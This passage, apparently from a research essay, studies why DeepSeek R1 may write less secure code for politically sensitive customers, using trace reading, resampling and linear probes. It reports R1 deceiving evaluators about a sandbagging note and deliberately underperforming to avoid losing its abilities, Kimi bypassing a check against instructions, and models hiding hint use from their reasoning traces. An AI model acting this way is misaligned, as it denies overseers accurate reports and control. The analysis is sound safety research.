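Distraction alone seems a weak explanation for a consistent rise of several points, although this evidence involves irrelevant code rather than an irrelevant customer, and R1 was not among the models tested.

### How associations change code security

Associations have produced larger effects in models from many companies. In *NameTrap* (2026), Chang, Chen and colleagues changed only the names of variables and functions in files that six coding agents had to complete. The flaw being tested for appeared in 1% to 13% of completions when the new names were neutral, and in 23% to 56% when the names were chosen for their associations.

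Part of that rise may be due to chance. The researchers kept only files that had shown no flaw in ten earlier attempts, and a file with a true flaw rate of 10% would pass that screen about 35% of the time. But the same screen applied to the neutral names, so it can't easily explain the difference between the two groups. Each set of chosen names had already produced the flaw in a trial run, which gave those names an advantage.

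*Usability as a Weapon* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on tasks that each model had already solved securely. Harmless-looking engineering requests made 56% to 61% of the solutions insecure, and requests for extra features made 82% to 86% insecure. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers searched for wording that would make the code insecure. Engineering requests that had worked on DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded on the other models only 5% to 16% of the time, which is probably closer to the effect of wording that nobody has optimised.

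Older models showed a similar pattern. In *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) found insecure code in 17.5% of cases when comments hinted at low standards and in 3% without such hints. Both figures are averages over four models, none newer than GPT-4, and the effect varied widely among them.

Explicit requests sometimes have no more influence than these hints. *CIPHER* (2026) measured flaws in cryptographic code from seven models. The vulnerability rate was 76.9% when the prompt steered towards insecure code, 74.2% when it was neutral and 71.7% when it asked for secure code. Adding Tibet to the control-system prompt raised the rate from 22.8% to 27.2%. If that increase is real, it multiplied the odds of a flaw by about 1.3, as did going from the secure wording to the insecure one in *CIPHER*.

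None of these effects depends on Chinese politics. They show that associations can be strong enough to explain CrowdStrike's figures, but they don't show that "Tibet" has such an association in R1.

### Whether models write worse code for some users

There is less evidence about different kinds of user. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote four versions of each of 165 Python tasks, ranging from the precise specification an expert might give to the vague, sometimes contradictory request a novice might make. The versions were about the same length, and none mentioned security. The table gives average vulnerability rates for ten models, counting only code that worked.

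| Type of weakness | Expert-style request | Novice-style request |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 49.8% |
| Handling of errors and unusual conditions | 23.1% | 58.6% |
| Protection mechanisms, such as cryptography | 31.9% | 38.0% |
| Neutralising untrusted input | 31.3% | 30.8% |

Rewording a request without changing its meaning changed these rates by a few points at most. But none of the prompts identified the user, and the novice versions left out information that the model then had to guess, so the result doesn't show that models treat novices worse.

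If the phrase "run by Uyghurs" makes R1 write code as it would for an amateur, its access control should worsen much more than its handling of untrusted input. The Uyghur app with the open administrators' panel fits this pattern, but a partly suppressed refusal that made R1 leave out steps could also explain it.

Experiments that did state an identity, such as those by Gupta and Eren and their colleagues, have mostly found little effect in Western models. The Chinese models that Booz Allen and Hirundo flagged did worse for American customers, while R1 did its best work for them. If Chinese models do have associations about clients, these evidently differ from model to model.

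### The predictions

The table shows what to expect if only one cause operates. "Worse" means a higher vulnerability rate than with no phrase.

| Cause | Equally odd neutral phrases | Disfavoured groups China doesn't censor | Non-Chinese models | General coding ability | Types of flaw | Content of the trace | Sensitivity direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-suppressed refusal | No change | Little change | No effect | Somewhat lower | Missing steps | Remarks about policy, thin plans | Code recovers |
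| Distraction | Worse | Worse | Similar effect, on different tasks | Lower | The usual mix, but more of it | Digressions or shorter reasoning | Little change |
| Bad association | No change | Worse | Worse for groups their training data disparages | Lower if the link is to poor code, otherwise intact | Beginners' mistakes or careless work | Normal, or remarks about the client | Partial recovery at most |
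| Trigger circuit | No change | No change | No effect | Intact | A few exploitable flaws, repeated | Normal | Little change, unless the circuit uses that direction |

A neutral phrase is a fair test only if it is as unexpected as the trigger. An industrial control system run by a puppet theatre is about as odd as one run by Falun Gong. CrowdStrike's published list has no such phrase, and the only place on it that isn't politically disputed is the United States. A tobacco lobby or a pyramid-selling company might be a suitable disfavoured group, since many people dislike them but models will usually still write code for them.

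For the column on other models, *InfoOps Bench* offers a useful design. It compares compliance on harmless claims with compliance on 50 claims critical of China, in both Chinese and Western models. For ten of the 19 models tested, compliance was less than 10 points lower on the critical claims, so a much larger drop points to political filtering rather than general caution about propaganda. A code study could likewise run every group's name through Chinese and Western models. CrowdStrike already ran its prompts on several Western models but reported only their baseline rates.

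The column on coding ability is less useful for telling the causes apart than it looks. Kroiz and Singh saw no obvious loss on ordinary programming problems, which counts slightly against distraction, but they could easily have missed a small loss.

The last column depends on how the investigator builds the sensitivity direction. If the sensitive prompts mention Falun Gong and the neutral ones mention a bakery, the direction may partly represent "a group people disapprove of". Removing the direction could then repair the code even if a bad association was the cause. Comparing Falun Gong with equally unpopular but uncensored groups reduces this problem.

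### The Islamic State as a test case

In the September 2025 figures, naming the Islamic State as the operator of the control system multiplied the odds of a flaw by about 2.5, compared with 1.3 for Tibet. If censorship specific to China were the main cause, the largest published effect should not involve a group that nearly every government and AI company opposes. This rough comparison favours some kind of general disapproval as the main cause.

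The Islamic State case doesn't settle which kind of cause is at work. China also bans the group, so it isn't a clean example of one that is disfavoured but uncensored. R1's ordinary training to refuse dangerous requests could also cause a half-suppressed refusal, with no politics involved. If R1 associated the group with clients who don't deserve good work, the result would be the same.

R1 refused roughly half the requests for both the Islamic State and Falun Gong, but it didn't refuse outright to work for Tibet or Taiwan. If half-suppressed refusals caused the flaws, code for Falun Gong should be nearly as bad as code for the Islamic State. But the Post grouped Falun Gong with Tibet and Taiwan as only "somewhat more apt" to get poor code. Without the actual figures, this is weak evidence that half-suppressed refusals aren't the cause.

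This is hard to test with Western models, because they refuse Islamic State projects. Even with R1, which accepted 39% of them, an investigator would need about 3,850 requests to get 1,500 programs. Using a milder group, such as the tobacco lobby, would be more practical and would reduce the risk that the few accepted requests are unusual.

### How the causes can combine

The causes can act in sequence. "Falun Gong" might activate an association with banned groups, which then activates refusal features. Blocking either step would repair the code, so a successful repair would not show that the blocked step was the only cause.

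The causes can also act in parallel. Distraction might shorten the plan while an association makes careless code more likely. Removing one would then repair only part of the damage. If either alone is enough to produce a flaw on a given task, removing just one might not help on that task, even though both contribute. Different triggers may also work in different ways. For example, a half-suppressed refusal might explain the Islamic State result, and distraction the one for Tibet.

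A series of prompts can give a first estimate of how much each cause contributes. Suppose the vulnerability rate is 19% with no phrase, 20% with an odd neutral phrase, 24% with a disfavoured but uncensored group and 27% with Tibet. Distraction would then account for about 1 point and general disapproval for 4, leaving 3 points for something specific to topics that China censors. This subtraction assumes that the groups are equally odd and equally disfavoured, and that the effects add up. Distinguishing 24% from 27% with 80% power also takes about 3,300 answers per condition, before any adjustment for repeated tasks.

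## Reading the reasoning traces

An investigator can start with R1's reasoning traces, because reading them requires no access to the model's activations. CrowdStrike read some of R1's traces, but only for requests that R1 went on to refuse.

### The refused Falun Gong requests

R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models that CrowdStrike tested almost always complied. In the traces behind these refusals, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the task, often with system requirements and code snippets. Occasionally it noted that the group was sensitive. In one trace, R1 wrote, "Assisting them might be against policies. But the user is asking for technical help", and decided to focus on the technical side. After the trace ended, R1 replied with only a one-sentence apology. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch" because it was running the raw weights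 without any outside filter, so the refusal had to come from the model itself.

The name suggests a purpose-built mechanism, but the traces don't establish that there is one, because ordinary training to refuse certain requests would also leave the refusal in the weights. The traces also aren't direct evidence about insecure code, since a refused request produces no code to examine. The relevant traces would be those the model produced when it wrote flawed programs for customers in Tibet, and CrowdStrike didn't describe any.

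The refusals do show that R1's answer can contradict its plan. An investigator could test whether the trace determines a refusal by keeping one finished trace fixed, having R1 write the answer 50 times, and repeating this for other traces. If some traces lead to a refusal nearly every time and others almost never, something in their text determines whether R1 refuses. If every trace leads to a refusal about 45% of the time, the outcome isn't determined until R1 starts the answer.

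*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* found a milder mismatch when R1 commented on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. In 72 cases (11.1% of the non-empty replies), the trace contained at least one of the prompt's keywords but the answer contained none. This never happened with 20 neutral topics. The study used DeepSeek's API, so a filter could have caused some of the mismatches.

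### Collecting and coding the traces

The test plan described earlier, with 300 tasks and five answers each, already produces 1,500 traces for Tibet and 1,500 for neutral places such as Norway. People could closely read and mark perhaps 200 from each group. A language model could mark the rest if its marks agree with theirs on the traces both have read.

The coders shouldn't know which group a trace came from, because someone who expects censorship will tend to find it. Replacing all place and group names with "the customer" hides most of the clues, but a remark about a "sensitive group" would still reveal which group the trace came from. One set of coders should therefore mark the political remarks, and another should judge the security plan from copies with those remarks removed.

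The first set of coders marks whether R1's trace contains any discussion of the customer beyond restating the prompt, and whether it mentions policy, law or sensitivity. The second set works through a checklist of safeguards fixed in advance for each task. For a login page, the checklist might include password hashing, protection against SQL injection, a limit on repeated attempts and a check that visitors to restricted pages have logged in. These coders also note the trace's length and any stated reason for leaving out a safeguard, such as keeping the example simple. Empty traces need their own category because one of the models distilled from R1 sometimes produces no reasoning on sensitive questions.

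Someone who hasn't seen the trace should then check the finished code against the same list, because a plausible trace can mislead its reader. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model looked for violations in records of another's actions. The model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or an explanation for the difference.

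Comparing the two checklists shows where a safeguard disappeared. The table uses invented results to show two ways the Tibet answers might get worse. Each column covers 100 answers and tracks the same safeguard.

| Safeguard | Neutral place | Tibet, thinner plans | Tibet, dropped while coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned and in the code | 70 | 62 | 62 |
| Planned but missing from the code | 5 | 6 | 13 |
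| Not planned but in the code | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Not planned and missing | 14 | 21 | 14 |
| Total missing | 19 | 27 | 27 |

Both Tibet columns have eight more answers without the safeguard than the column for the neutral place. In the first, seven of those eight come from plans that never included it, so most of the damage occurred during the reasoning. In the second, R1's plans include the safeguard as often as they do for the neutral place, 75 times in 100, so the extra omissions occur while it writes the code.

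The investigator should also compare secure and insecure answers within the Tibet group. Suppose 408 of the 1,500 answers are flawed (27.2%), and a remark on policy appears in 60 of the traces behind them but in only 55 of the 1,092 traces behind secure answers. Answers with the remark would then be flawed 52% of the time, compared with 25% for the rest. Even so, the remarks could explain only about 2 points of the 8.2-point rise. If answers with the remark had been flawed 25% of the time, there would have been about 31 fewer flawed answers among the 1,500. Difficult tasks might also produce both more remarks and more flaws, so it is best to compare answers to the same task.

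### Which cause each pattern favours

| Pattern behind the flawed code | Cause it favours | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks about policy, then a plan with steps missing | Half-suppressed refusal | Whether plans without the remark lack the same steps |
| Digressions about the customer, or unusually short reasoning | Distraction | Whether an equally odd neutral customer has the same effect |
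| A plan for a "simple demo", or disparaging remarks about the client | Bad association | Whether an unpopular but uncensored client gets similar plans |
| A complete plan, with various safeguards missing from the code | Half-suppressed refusal that acts after the trace | Whether refusals also follow complete plans |
| A complete plan, with the same exploitable flaw in the code each time | Trigger circuit | Whether the flaw also appears without the trigger |

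None of these patterns is conclusive. R1 also leaves out planned safeguards by accident, as it did in five cases in the neutral column above, so only an increase over the neutral group counts as evidence.

Even an explicit plan to weaken the code wouldn't identify the cause. Reasoning models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad advice have produced both openly harmful plans and harmless-sounding rationalisations. Some models with implanted backdoors mention the trigger's influence in their traces, so a remark about the trigger doesn't rule out a backdoor.

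### Whether the trace reports what drove the answer

All of this depends on the trace being faithful, meaning that it reports what drove the answer. Researchers usually test this by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint towards one option, such as a statement that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

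*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the best-known results, which Anthropic published in 2025. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a long and detailed trace isn't necessarily more reliable.

Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. R1's figure was 74.8%, nearly twice what Anthropic had found. Part of that gap may come from how each study decided what counts as an acknowledgment. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to authority, agreement between methods was as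 low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The acknowledgment rate also depends on the kind of influence. Hints that encouraged a model to stay consistent with an earlier answer had the lowest rate in Young's test, at 35.5%. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. It is therefore hard to say which rate would apply to the word "Tibet", which points towards no particular answer and changes the code only slightly.

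A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the trace and the visible answer separately for keywords. Of 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint, 55.4% had a relevant word only in the trace, and 11.8% had none in either. R1 had one of the lower trace-only shares, at 23.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had 93.0%. A gap between trace and answer is therefore common in models from outside China too, although omitting a hint is a smaller discrepancy than planning a program and then refusing to write it.

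A keyword search would be a poor measure for the coding experiment. R1 may well begin by restating that the customer is in Tibet, and the search would count that as an acknowledgment even if the location had no effect on the code.

The opposite mistake is possible too. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the steps of a trace without appearing by name, according to Exame's report on their work, which was presented in July 2026. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful by other measures. In R1's case, "Tibet" might lead to a plan for a small office with no technical staff. Coders who looked only for political words would miss this, but the checklist of safeguards might reveal its consequences.

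Misleading traces also occur without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models in separate prompts whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time.

At these rates, finding no political remarks in 20 traces behind flawed answers is weak evidence against a political cause. If 19% of answers are flawed without the phrase and 27.2% with it, the phrase causes only about 30% of the flawed Tibet answers, assuming that it never prevents a flaw. Suppose a political reaction causes all of those, and R1 mentions it at one of the two measured rates, 39% or 74.8%. Then only 12% to 23% of the traces behind flawed answers would contain a relevant remark, or two to five in a sample of 20. At the lower rate,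 20 traces would have an 8% chance of containing none. If Tibet adds only 4.4 points to the control-system rate, that chance rises to 27%.

### When training has changed the trace

A model can learn to leave an influence out of its trace. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a one-billion-parameter Google Gemma model to use answer hints without saying so. Its accuracy was 98% with hints and 38% without, but its traces never mentioned the hints and gave made-up reasoning instead. A developer could in principle hide a backdoor from trace readers in the same way.

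Training can have this effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent there, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

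*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a fuller account from Google's safety card, which reports that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, so the model hadn't started avoiding them. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The drop in related words could be much larger if the reasoning also covered each shortcut more briefly. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, such remarks stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

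R1 may have been trained under similar pressure. According to DeepSeek's paper, the harmlessness reward in the last training stage applied to the entire response, including the reasoning. If this reward penalised political remarks, R1 could have learned to write fewer of them while still reacting to the topic. DeepSeek hasn't published enough about the reward to tell whether it did. The distilled models did not go through that stage, so their traces would be a useful comparison, although they were trained on samples that DeepSeek had already filtered and edited.

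R1 probably can't conceal its reasoning on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that R1 followed instructions about what to write in its trace only 0.1% of the time.

### Deleting a sentence and resampling

Counting remarks can show that they correlate with bad code, but not that they contribute to it. To test whether a remark contributes, an investigator can cut the trace just before it and have the model write the rest of the trace and the answer, rejecting any new sentence that expresses the same idea. This works better than deleting the remark from a finished trace, where later sentences may repeat the idea or depend on it.

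Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues did this with R1 in an experiment on deception. They gave R1 an easy mathematics test along with a note, supposedly from an earlier instance of R1. According to the note, the earlier instance had made the questions too easy on purpose, so that the results couldn't help anyone deploy the model in autonomous weapons. The researchers then asked R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious. In 46.9% of runs it answered no, which they counted as deception.

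When the note came from a whistleblowing developer, the rate was 7.4%. In its traces, R1 had often reasoned that it was the same model as the note's author and so shared its values, which may explain why the source mattered. The researchers resampled the traces from the first sentence about the note's source, using another model to detect and reject any new sentences about it. The deception rate fell from 46.9% to 33.0%.

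The sentences therefore seem to have contributed to the deception. But removing them closed only about 35% of the gap between the two sources (13.9 of 39.5 points). The prompt still showed who had written the note, which could influence R1's answer without any explicit argument in the trace.

The group also used a simpler method to score individual sentences. They generated 50 continuations from just before a sentence and 50 from just after it, and took the difference in the deception rate as the sentence's effect. In the two traces they examined this way, sentences about the previous instance raised R1's deception rate.

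Scoring single sentences is less practical for code security, because the effect is much smaller. With a vulnerability rate of 27%, the difference between two sets of 50 runs has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is larger than the entire Tibet effect. A trace of 60 sentences would also need 3,050 runs, 50 from the start of the trace and 50 from the end of each sentence.

Testing a type of sentence across many traces is more feasible. If R1's code were flawed in 45% of runs with a remark about policy, and in 30% after resampling without it, about 160 runs of each kind would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. The investigator should choose traces because they contain the remark, not because their code was flawed. If every original answer in the sample is flawed, the rate can only stay the same or fall when R1 writes new ones, whatever the investigator removes.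 The investigator also needs a control in which R1 writes new continuations from the same points with the remark left in place.

Replacing the whole trace gives a broader test. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* used a version of this method on political questions, feeding R1's traces to another DeepSeek model, V3, and comparing V3's answers with R1's. For code, R1 should write both programs, so that differences between the models don't affect the result. The investigator could take a trace for a firm in Norway, change "Norway" to "Tibet", place it after the Tibet prompt and have R1 write the program. If the vulnerability rate falls from 27% to about 20%, most of the effect passes through the trace. If it stays at 27%, the word "Tibet" in the prompt affects the code without acting through the trace.

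### Hypotheses first, then interventions

The same researchers present this method as a two-step protocol in *Model Incrimination* (2026). Investigators first read traces to form hypotheses about why a model did something, then test those hypotheses by changing the model's environment. Since nobody knows the true reason for the behaviour, the researchers look for an explanation that several independent experiments support.

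The first step doesn't require a faithful trace, because a hypothesis can be useful even if later tests reject it. A related post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, argues that investigators need traces to find the right questions. Being able to answer any yes-or-no question reliably from a trace would be of limited use to an investigator who didn't know what to ask.

In one example from the post, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check for a certain kind of error to a software project and save the change. The project already contained many such errors, and the check blocked the save until they were fixed. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check, against its instructions. Its traces often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, which suggested that it was avoiding effort. If so, it should bypass the check less often when there were fewer errors,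 and it did. The researchers also considered whether Kimi mistakenly believed that it should leave the errors alone, but when they asked it about the situation as an outside observer, it never recommended leaving them. Whether such behaviour is misalignment or a mistake is a separate question.

The reasons that appear most often in a model's explanations aren't always the ones that most affect its behavior. In another of the group's experiments, a newer model, Kimi K2.5, edited a funding email after finding out that the company's technology supported mass surveillance. It added a warning for investors in 65% of runs. When the researchers had it justify its edits, its justifications mentioned investor protection and legal compliance in nearly every case, and ethics in 84%. Yet removing the ethical problem from the documents lowered the warning rate to 35%, while removing the legal or financial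 concerns lowered it only to about 55%.

Traces can also help check whether an intervention worked as intended. In one test, R1 deliberately did badly at mathematics after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of its abilities. Its traces suggested that it had mistaken this warning for an instruction to underperform. When the researchers added a sentence saying they wanted to measure its maximum ability, R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. The traces showed that it noticed the sentence but gave the warning priority. More thorough changes to the prompt reduced the rate to 6.3%, so the first result hadn't disproved the hypothesis that R1 misunderstood the warning.

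An investigator could use the same method to test whether concern about policy, as in CrowdStrike's "against policies" remark, makes R1's code worse. They would add a line to the system prompt, for both the Tibet and the neutral prompts, stating that company policy allows work for every customer. If the remarks disappear and the Tibet rate falls towards the neutral one, that supports the hypothesis. If the remarks disappear but the gap remains, either the concern wasn't the cause or R1 still reacts to the topic without writing about it, and the investigator couldn't tell which from the traces. If the remarks continue, the added line didn't work and the result provides little evidence either way.

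## Testing with linear probes what the model represents

If R1 stops mentioning policy but its code for Tibet stays worse, its traces can't show whether it still reacts to the topic. A linear probe might show this, because it uses the model's activations instead of its words.

### Building a probe

The investigator starts with matched prompts, such as 300 coding tasks, each written once for a firm in Tibet and once for a firm in Norway. The investigator runs the model on each prompt and saves the activation at the last token. A token's activation can draw only on that token and the text before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole prompt. Chat prompts usually end with the same marker, so differences at that position must come from earlier text.

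Frank used a ridge classifier, a common choice of probe. It computes one weight for each number in the activation:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

X is a table of activations with one row per prompt, and y lists the labels, 1 for sensitive and 0 for neutral. I is the identity matrix, and λ, which Frank set to 1, controls how strongly the formula penalises large weights. The λ term also makes the formula solvable, because XᵀX has no inverse when there are fewer prompts than numbers in each activation. The investigator scores a prompt by multiplying each number in its activation by the matching weight and adding the results. A score above 0.5 counts as sensitive.

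For the four toy prompts in the introduction, this formula gives weights of about (0.09, −0.10, 0.16). The Tibet prompts then score 0.98 and 0.97, and the plain ones 0.05 and 0.04. Subtracting averages gave the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) for the same data, so a probe's weights and a direction computed from averages are related but not interchangeable.

Each layer needs its own probe because a model can represent the same property differently at different layers, or not at all at some of them. The investigator should choose the best layer using one set of prompts and report the probe's accuracy there on another set.

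### Three properties to probe for

| Property | What to compare | Source of the labels | Where to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political sensitivity | The same task for Tibet and for Norway | The prompt | End of the prompt |
| Impending refusal | Falun Gong requests that R1 refuses and ones it accepts | R1's behaviour | End of the prompt and end of the trace |
| Insecure code | Flawed and secure answers to the same task | The security judge | End of the trace and during the code |

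A refusal probe should be trained on refused and accepted requests that all mention the same group. If every refused request mentioned Falun Gong and no accepted one did, the probe could learn to detect the topic instead of refusal. R1 refused 45% of its Falun Gong requests, so that group provides examples of both outcomes. Repeated runs of one prompt have the same activation at the prompt's last token, so the label there should be the refusal rate over many runs. By the end of the trace, each run has its own activation, which can be labeled with that run's outcome.

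Frank's results suggest that sensitivity and refusal need separate probes. The study compared the direction for political prompts with a direction for harmful requests by measuring their cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. In the distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the cosine stayed between −0.03 and 0.06 at every depth reported. This comparison concerns harmful content rather than refusal itself, and *How Alignment Routes* cites research showing that models also represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

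Such comparisons need enough data. Frank found a cosine of 0.83 for one model with only 8 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, but 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends using at least 60 to 90 pairs.

### Why 100% accuracy means little

Frank's probes separated political from neutral prompts perfectly in all nine models, but they did equally well at separating food from technology prompts and at fitting shuffled labels. The model in those control tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, has 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a probe has 4,096 weights to set. Frank had 48 prompts, 24 of each kind. Requiring the right score for every prompt gives 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which nearly always have infinitely many exact solutions, however the prompts are labeled. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence that the model represents political sensitivity.

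A probe that scores well on new prompts from the same dataset may still fail on other data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise harmful requests. The probes scored above 98% on new prompts from the same dataset, but a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%. Probes trained on one collection of harmful requests recognised between 0% and 43% of those in two other collections. They also misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

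A sensitivity probe could likewise learn to recognise the word "Tibet" and little else. The investigator should train a word-counting classifier on the same prompts and check that the probe outperforms it. The test set should also include prompts that use the name with little political content, such as one about a breeder of Tibetan mastiffs, and prompts that raise the politics without the name, such as one about "followers of an exiled Buddhist leader".

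### Testing on a topic the probe has not seen

In the more informative test, Frank trained each probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth. The six topics were Tiananmen Square, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, Hong Kong, and COVID. A probe that had only learned to recognise "Tibet" would do no better than chance on Xinjiang.

For the distilled DeepSeek model, probe accuracy at the best layer averaged 93.8% over the six topics and was lowest on Xinjiang, at 75%. Frank tested shuffled labels in a similar way, but divided the prompts into six groups without holding out whole topics. Accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, while the true labels gave 73% to 100% depending on the model. So the models seem to represent something that sensitive topics share.

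This result is based on a small number of prompts. The paper's list of prompts per topic adds up to 24 rather than 48. But two models scored 94% on Tiananmen, which is impossible with fewer than 16 prompts, so the true counts are probably double those listed. If so, 93.8% means three or four errors in 48. Frank also picked the best layer after seeing the results, which tends to inflate the score. The inflation was probably modest for the DeepSeek model, because its average score over a fixed band of middle layers was within 6 points of its best layer's score.

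Frank's prompts were about politics rather than coding, and *How Alignment Routes* found that the same keyword scored differently depending on how the prompt framed it. "Tibet" might therefore score high in a question about independence and low in a request for a payment form. To study the coding effect, the investigator should train the probe on coding prompts that name five of the triggers, then test it on new tasks that name a sixth. The neutral group should again include unpopular but uncensored clients, such as the tobacco lobby.

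### Detecting a topic without censoring it

Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, refused none of Frank's political prompts in English and 6.2% in Chinese, although probes detected the political content. Frank interprets this to mean that the model represents the topic, but its training never connected that representation to refusal.

But Yi is weak evidence for this. Frank excluded it from the main results because of data quality problems, and reported no accuracy for it on unseen topics. A low refusal rate also doesn't rule out censorship, since other models in the study answered every question but with a strong slant.

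A comparison of two other models is stronger evidence for the same point. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 94.8% on unseen topics, almost the same as the distilled DeepSeek model. Human reviewers then read 32 Chinese-language answers from each model. They judged 88% of GLM's answers accurate and none to be propaganda, compared with none accurate and 78% propaganda for DeepSeek.

If the same detection can accompany such different behaviour, detection alone can't explain worse code. Evidence that R1 represents a Tibetan customer as sensitive would be consistent with a half-suppressed refusal, but also with no effect on the code. If a well-tested probe found no such signal, that would be evidence against a half-suppressed refusal, though R1 might still represent sensitivity in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

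### Whether a higher sensitivity score predicts more flaws

A more useful test is to check, using only answers to trigger prompts, whether those with higher sensitivity scores have more flaws in their code. This requires the score to vary, but a score measured at the end of the prompt is the same each time R1 answers that prompt. The investigator could write roughly ten versions of each trigger, such as "based in Tibet", "run by Tibetan exiles" and "for a school in Lhasa". Averaging the score over each trace would also make it vary, but then a flawed plan could be raising the score, because R1 might write more about the customer after a plan went wrong for another reason.

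The comparison must hold the task fixed, as the table shows with two sets of invented results for 400 answers.

| Task | Sensitivity score | Answers | Flawed, if the score doesn't matter | Flawed, if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login page | Low | 160 | 24 (15%) | 16 (10%) |
| Login page | High | 40 | 6 (15%) | 8 (20%) |
| Control system | Low | 40 | 16 (40%) | 14 (35%) |
| Control system | High | 160 | 64 (40%) | 72 (45%) |
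| Both tasks | Low | 200 | 40 (20%) | 30 (15%) |
| Both tasks | High | 200 | 70 (35%) | 80 (40%) |

In the first set of results, high-scoring answers are flawed 35% of the time and low-scoring ones 20%, even though the score makes no difference within either task. The gap arises entirely because control systems are harder to program securely and also tend to get higher scores, perhaps because infrastructure is itself a sensitive subject. In the second set, high-scoring answers are flawed more often within each task, by 10 percentage points, but ignoring the task inflates the gap to 25.

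A gap of 10 points is about 1.9 standard errors with these 400 answers, and would be about 3.7 with 1,500. The true uncertainty is larger if many answers come from the same prompt, because those answers share a score.

Holding the task fixed doesn't remove every confounder. "Run by Tibetan exiles" may score higher on sensitivity than "based in Tibet", but it may also suggest a small client with no technical staff. If that suggestion causes the flaws, the sensitivity score will still predict them. The investigator can check this by replacing Tibet with a neutral country in both wordings, giving "run by Norwegian exiles" and "based in Norway". If the code gets worse by the same amount, sensitivity isn't the reason.

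Finding no correlation can also mislead. If all the Tibet wordings score about equally high, the scores vary too little to reveal a link, even if sensitivity causes every extra flaw.

### Predicting insecure code before the model writes it

*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) describes a similar design, but without political triggers. The study made tiny changes to coding prompts, such as replacing one character, and tested them on three code models, including DeepSeek-Coder. These changes alone sometimes turned secure code into vulnerable code. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder to omit a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder. A meaningless difference between two trigger wordings can therefore affect whether the code is secure, which is another reason to use many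 wordings.

The researchers then trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the code the model was about to write would work and be secure. Each probe covered a single task in one programming language, so it couldn't score well just by telling easy tasks from hard ones. The average AUC, which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, was about 0.70. Guessing would give 0.5. Some failures were programs that didn't work, so the AUC doesn't measure only how well the probes predict security.

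Probes predicted flaws in handling untrusted input better (0.753) than insecure settings, such as a weak encryption algorithm (0.674). Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model settles the overall structure of a program early but makes local choices only when it reaches them. If that is right, a probe at the end of the prompt might predict the missing login check in CrowdStrike's Uyghur app better than its weak password hashing. A probe at the end of R1's reasoning trace should be more informative for both, because R1 writes a long trace before its code.

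### Whether a model registers flaws in finished code

In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026), eight models read pairs of finished C programs, one vulnerable and one repaired. The vulnerable version scored higher along a single direction in the model's activations in roughly 83% to 88% of pairs, depending on the model. But when a probe classified programs one at a time, its AUC was at most about 0.65.

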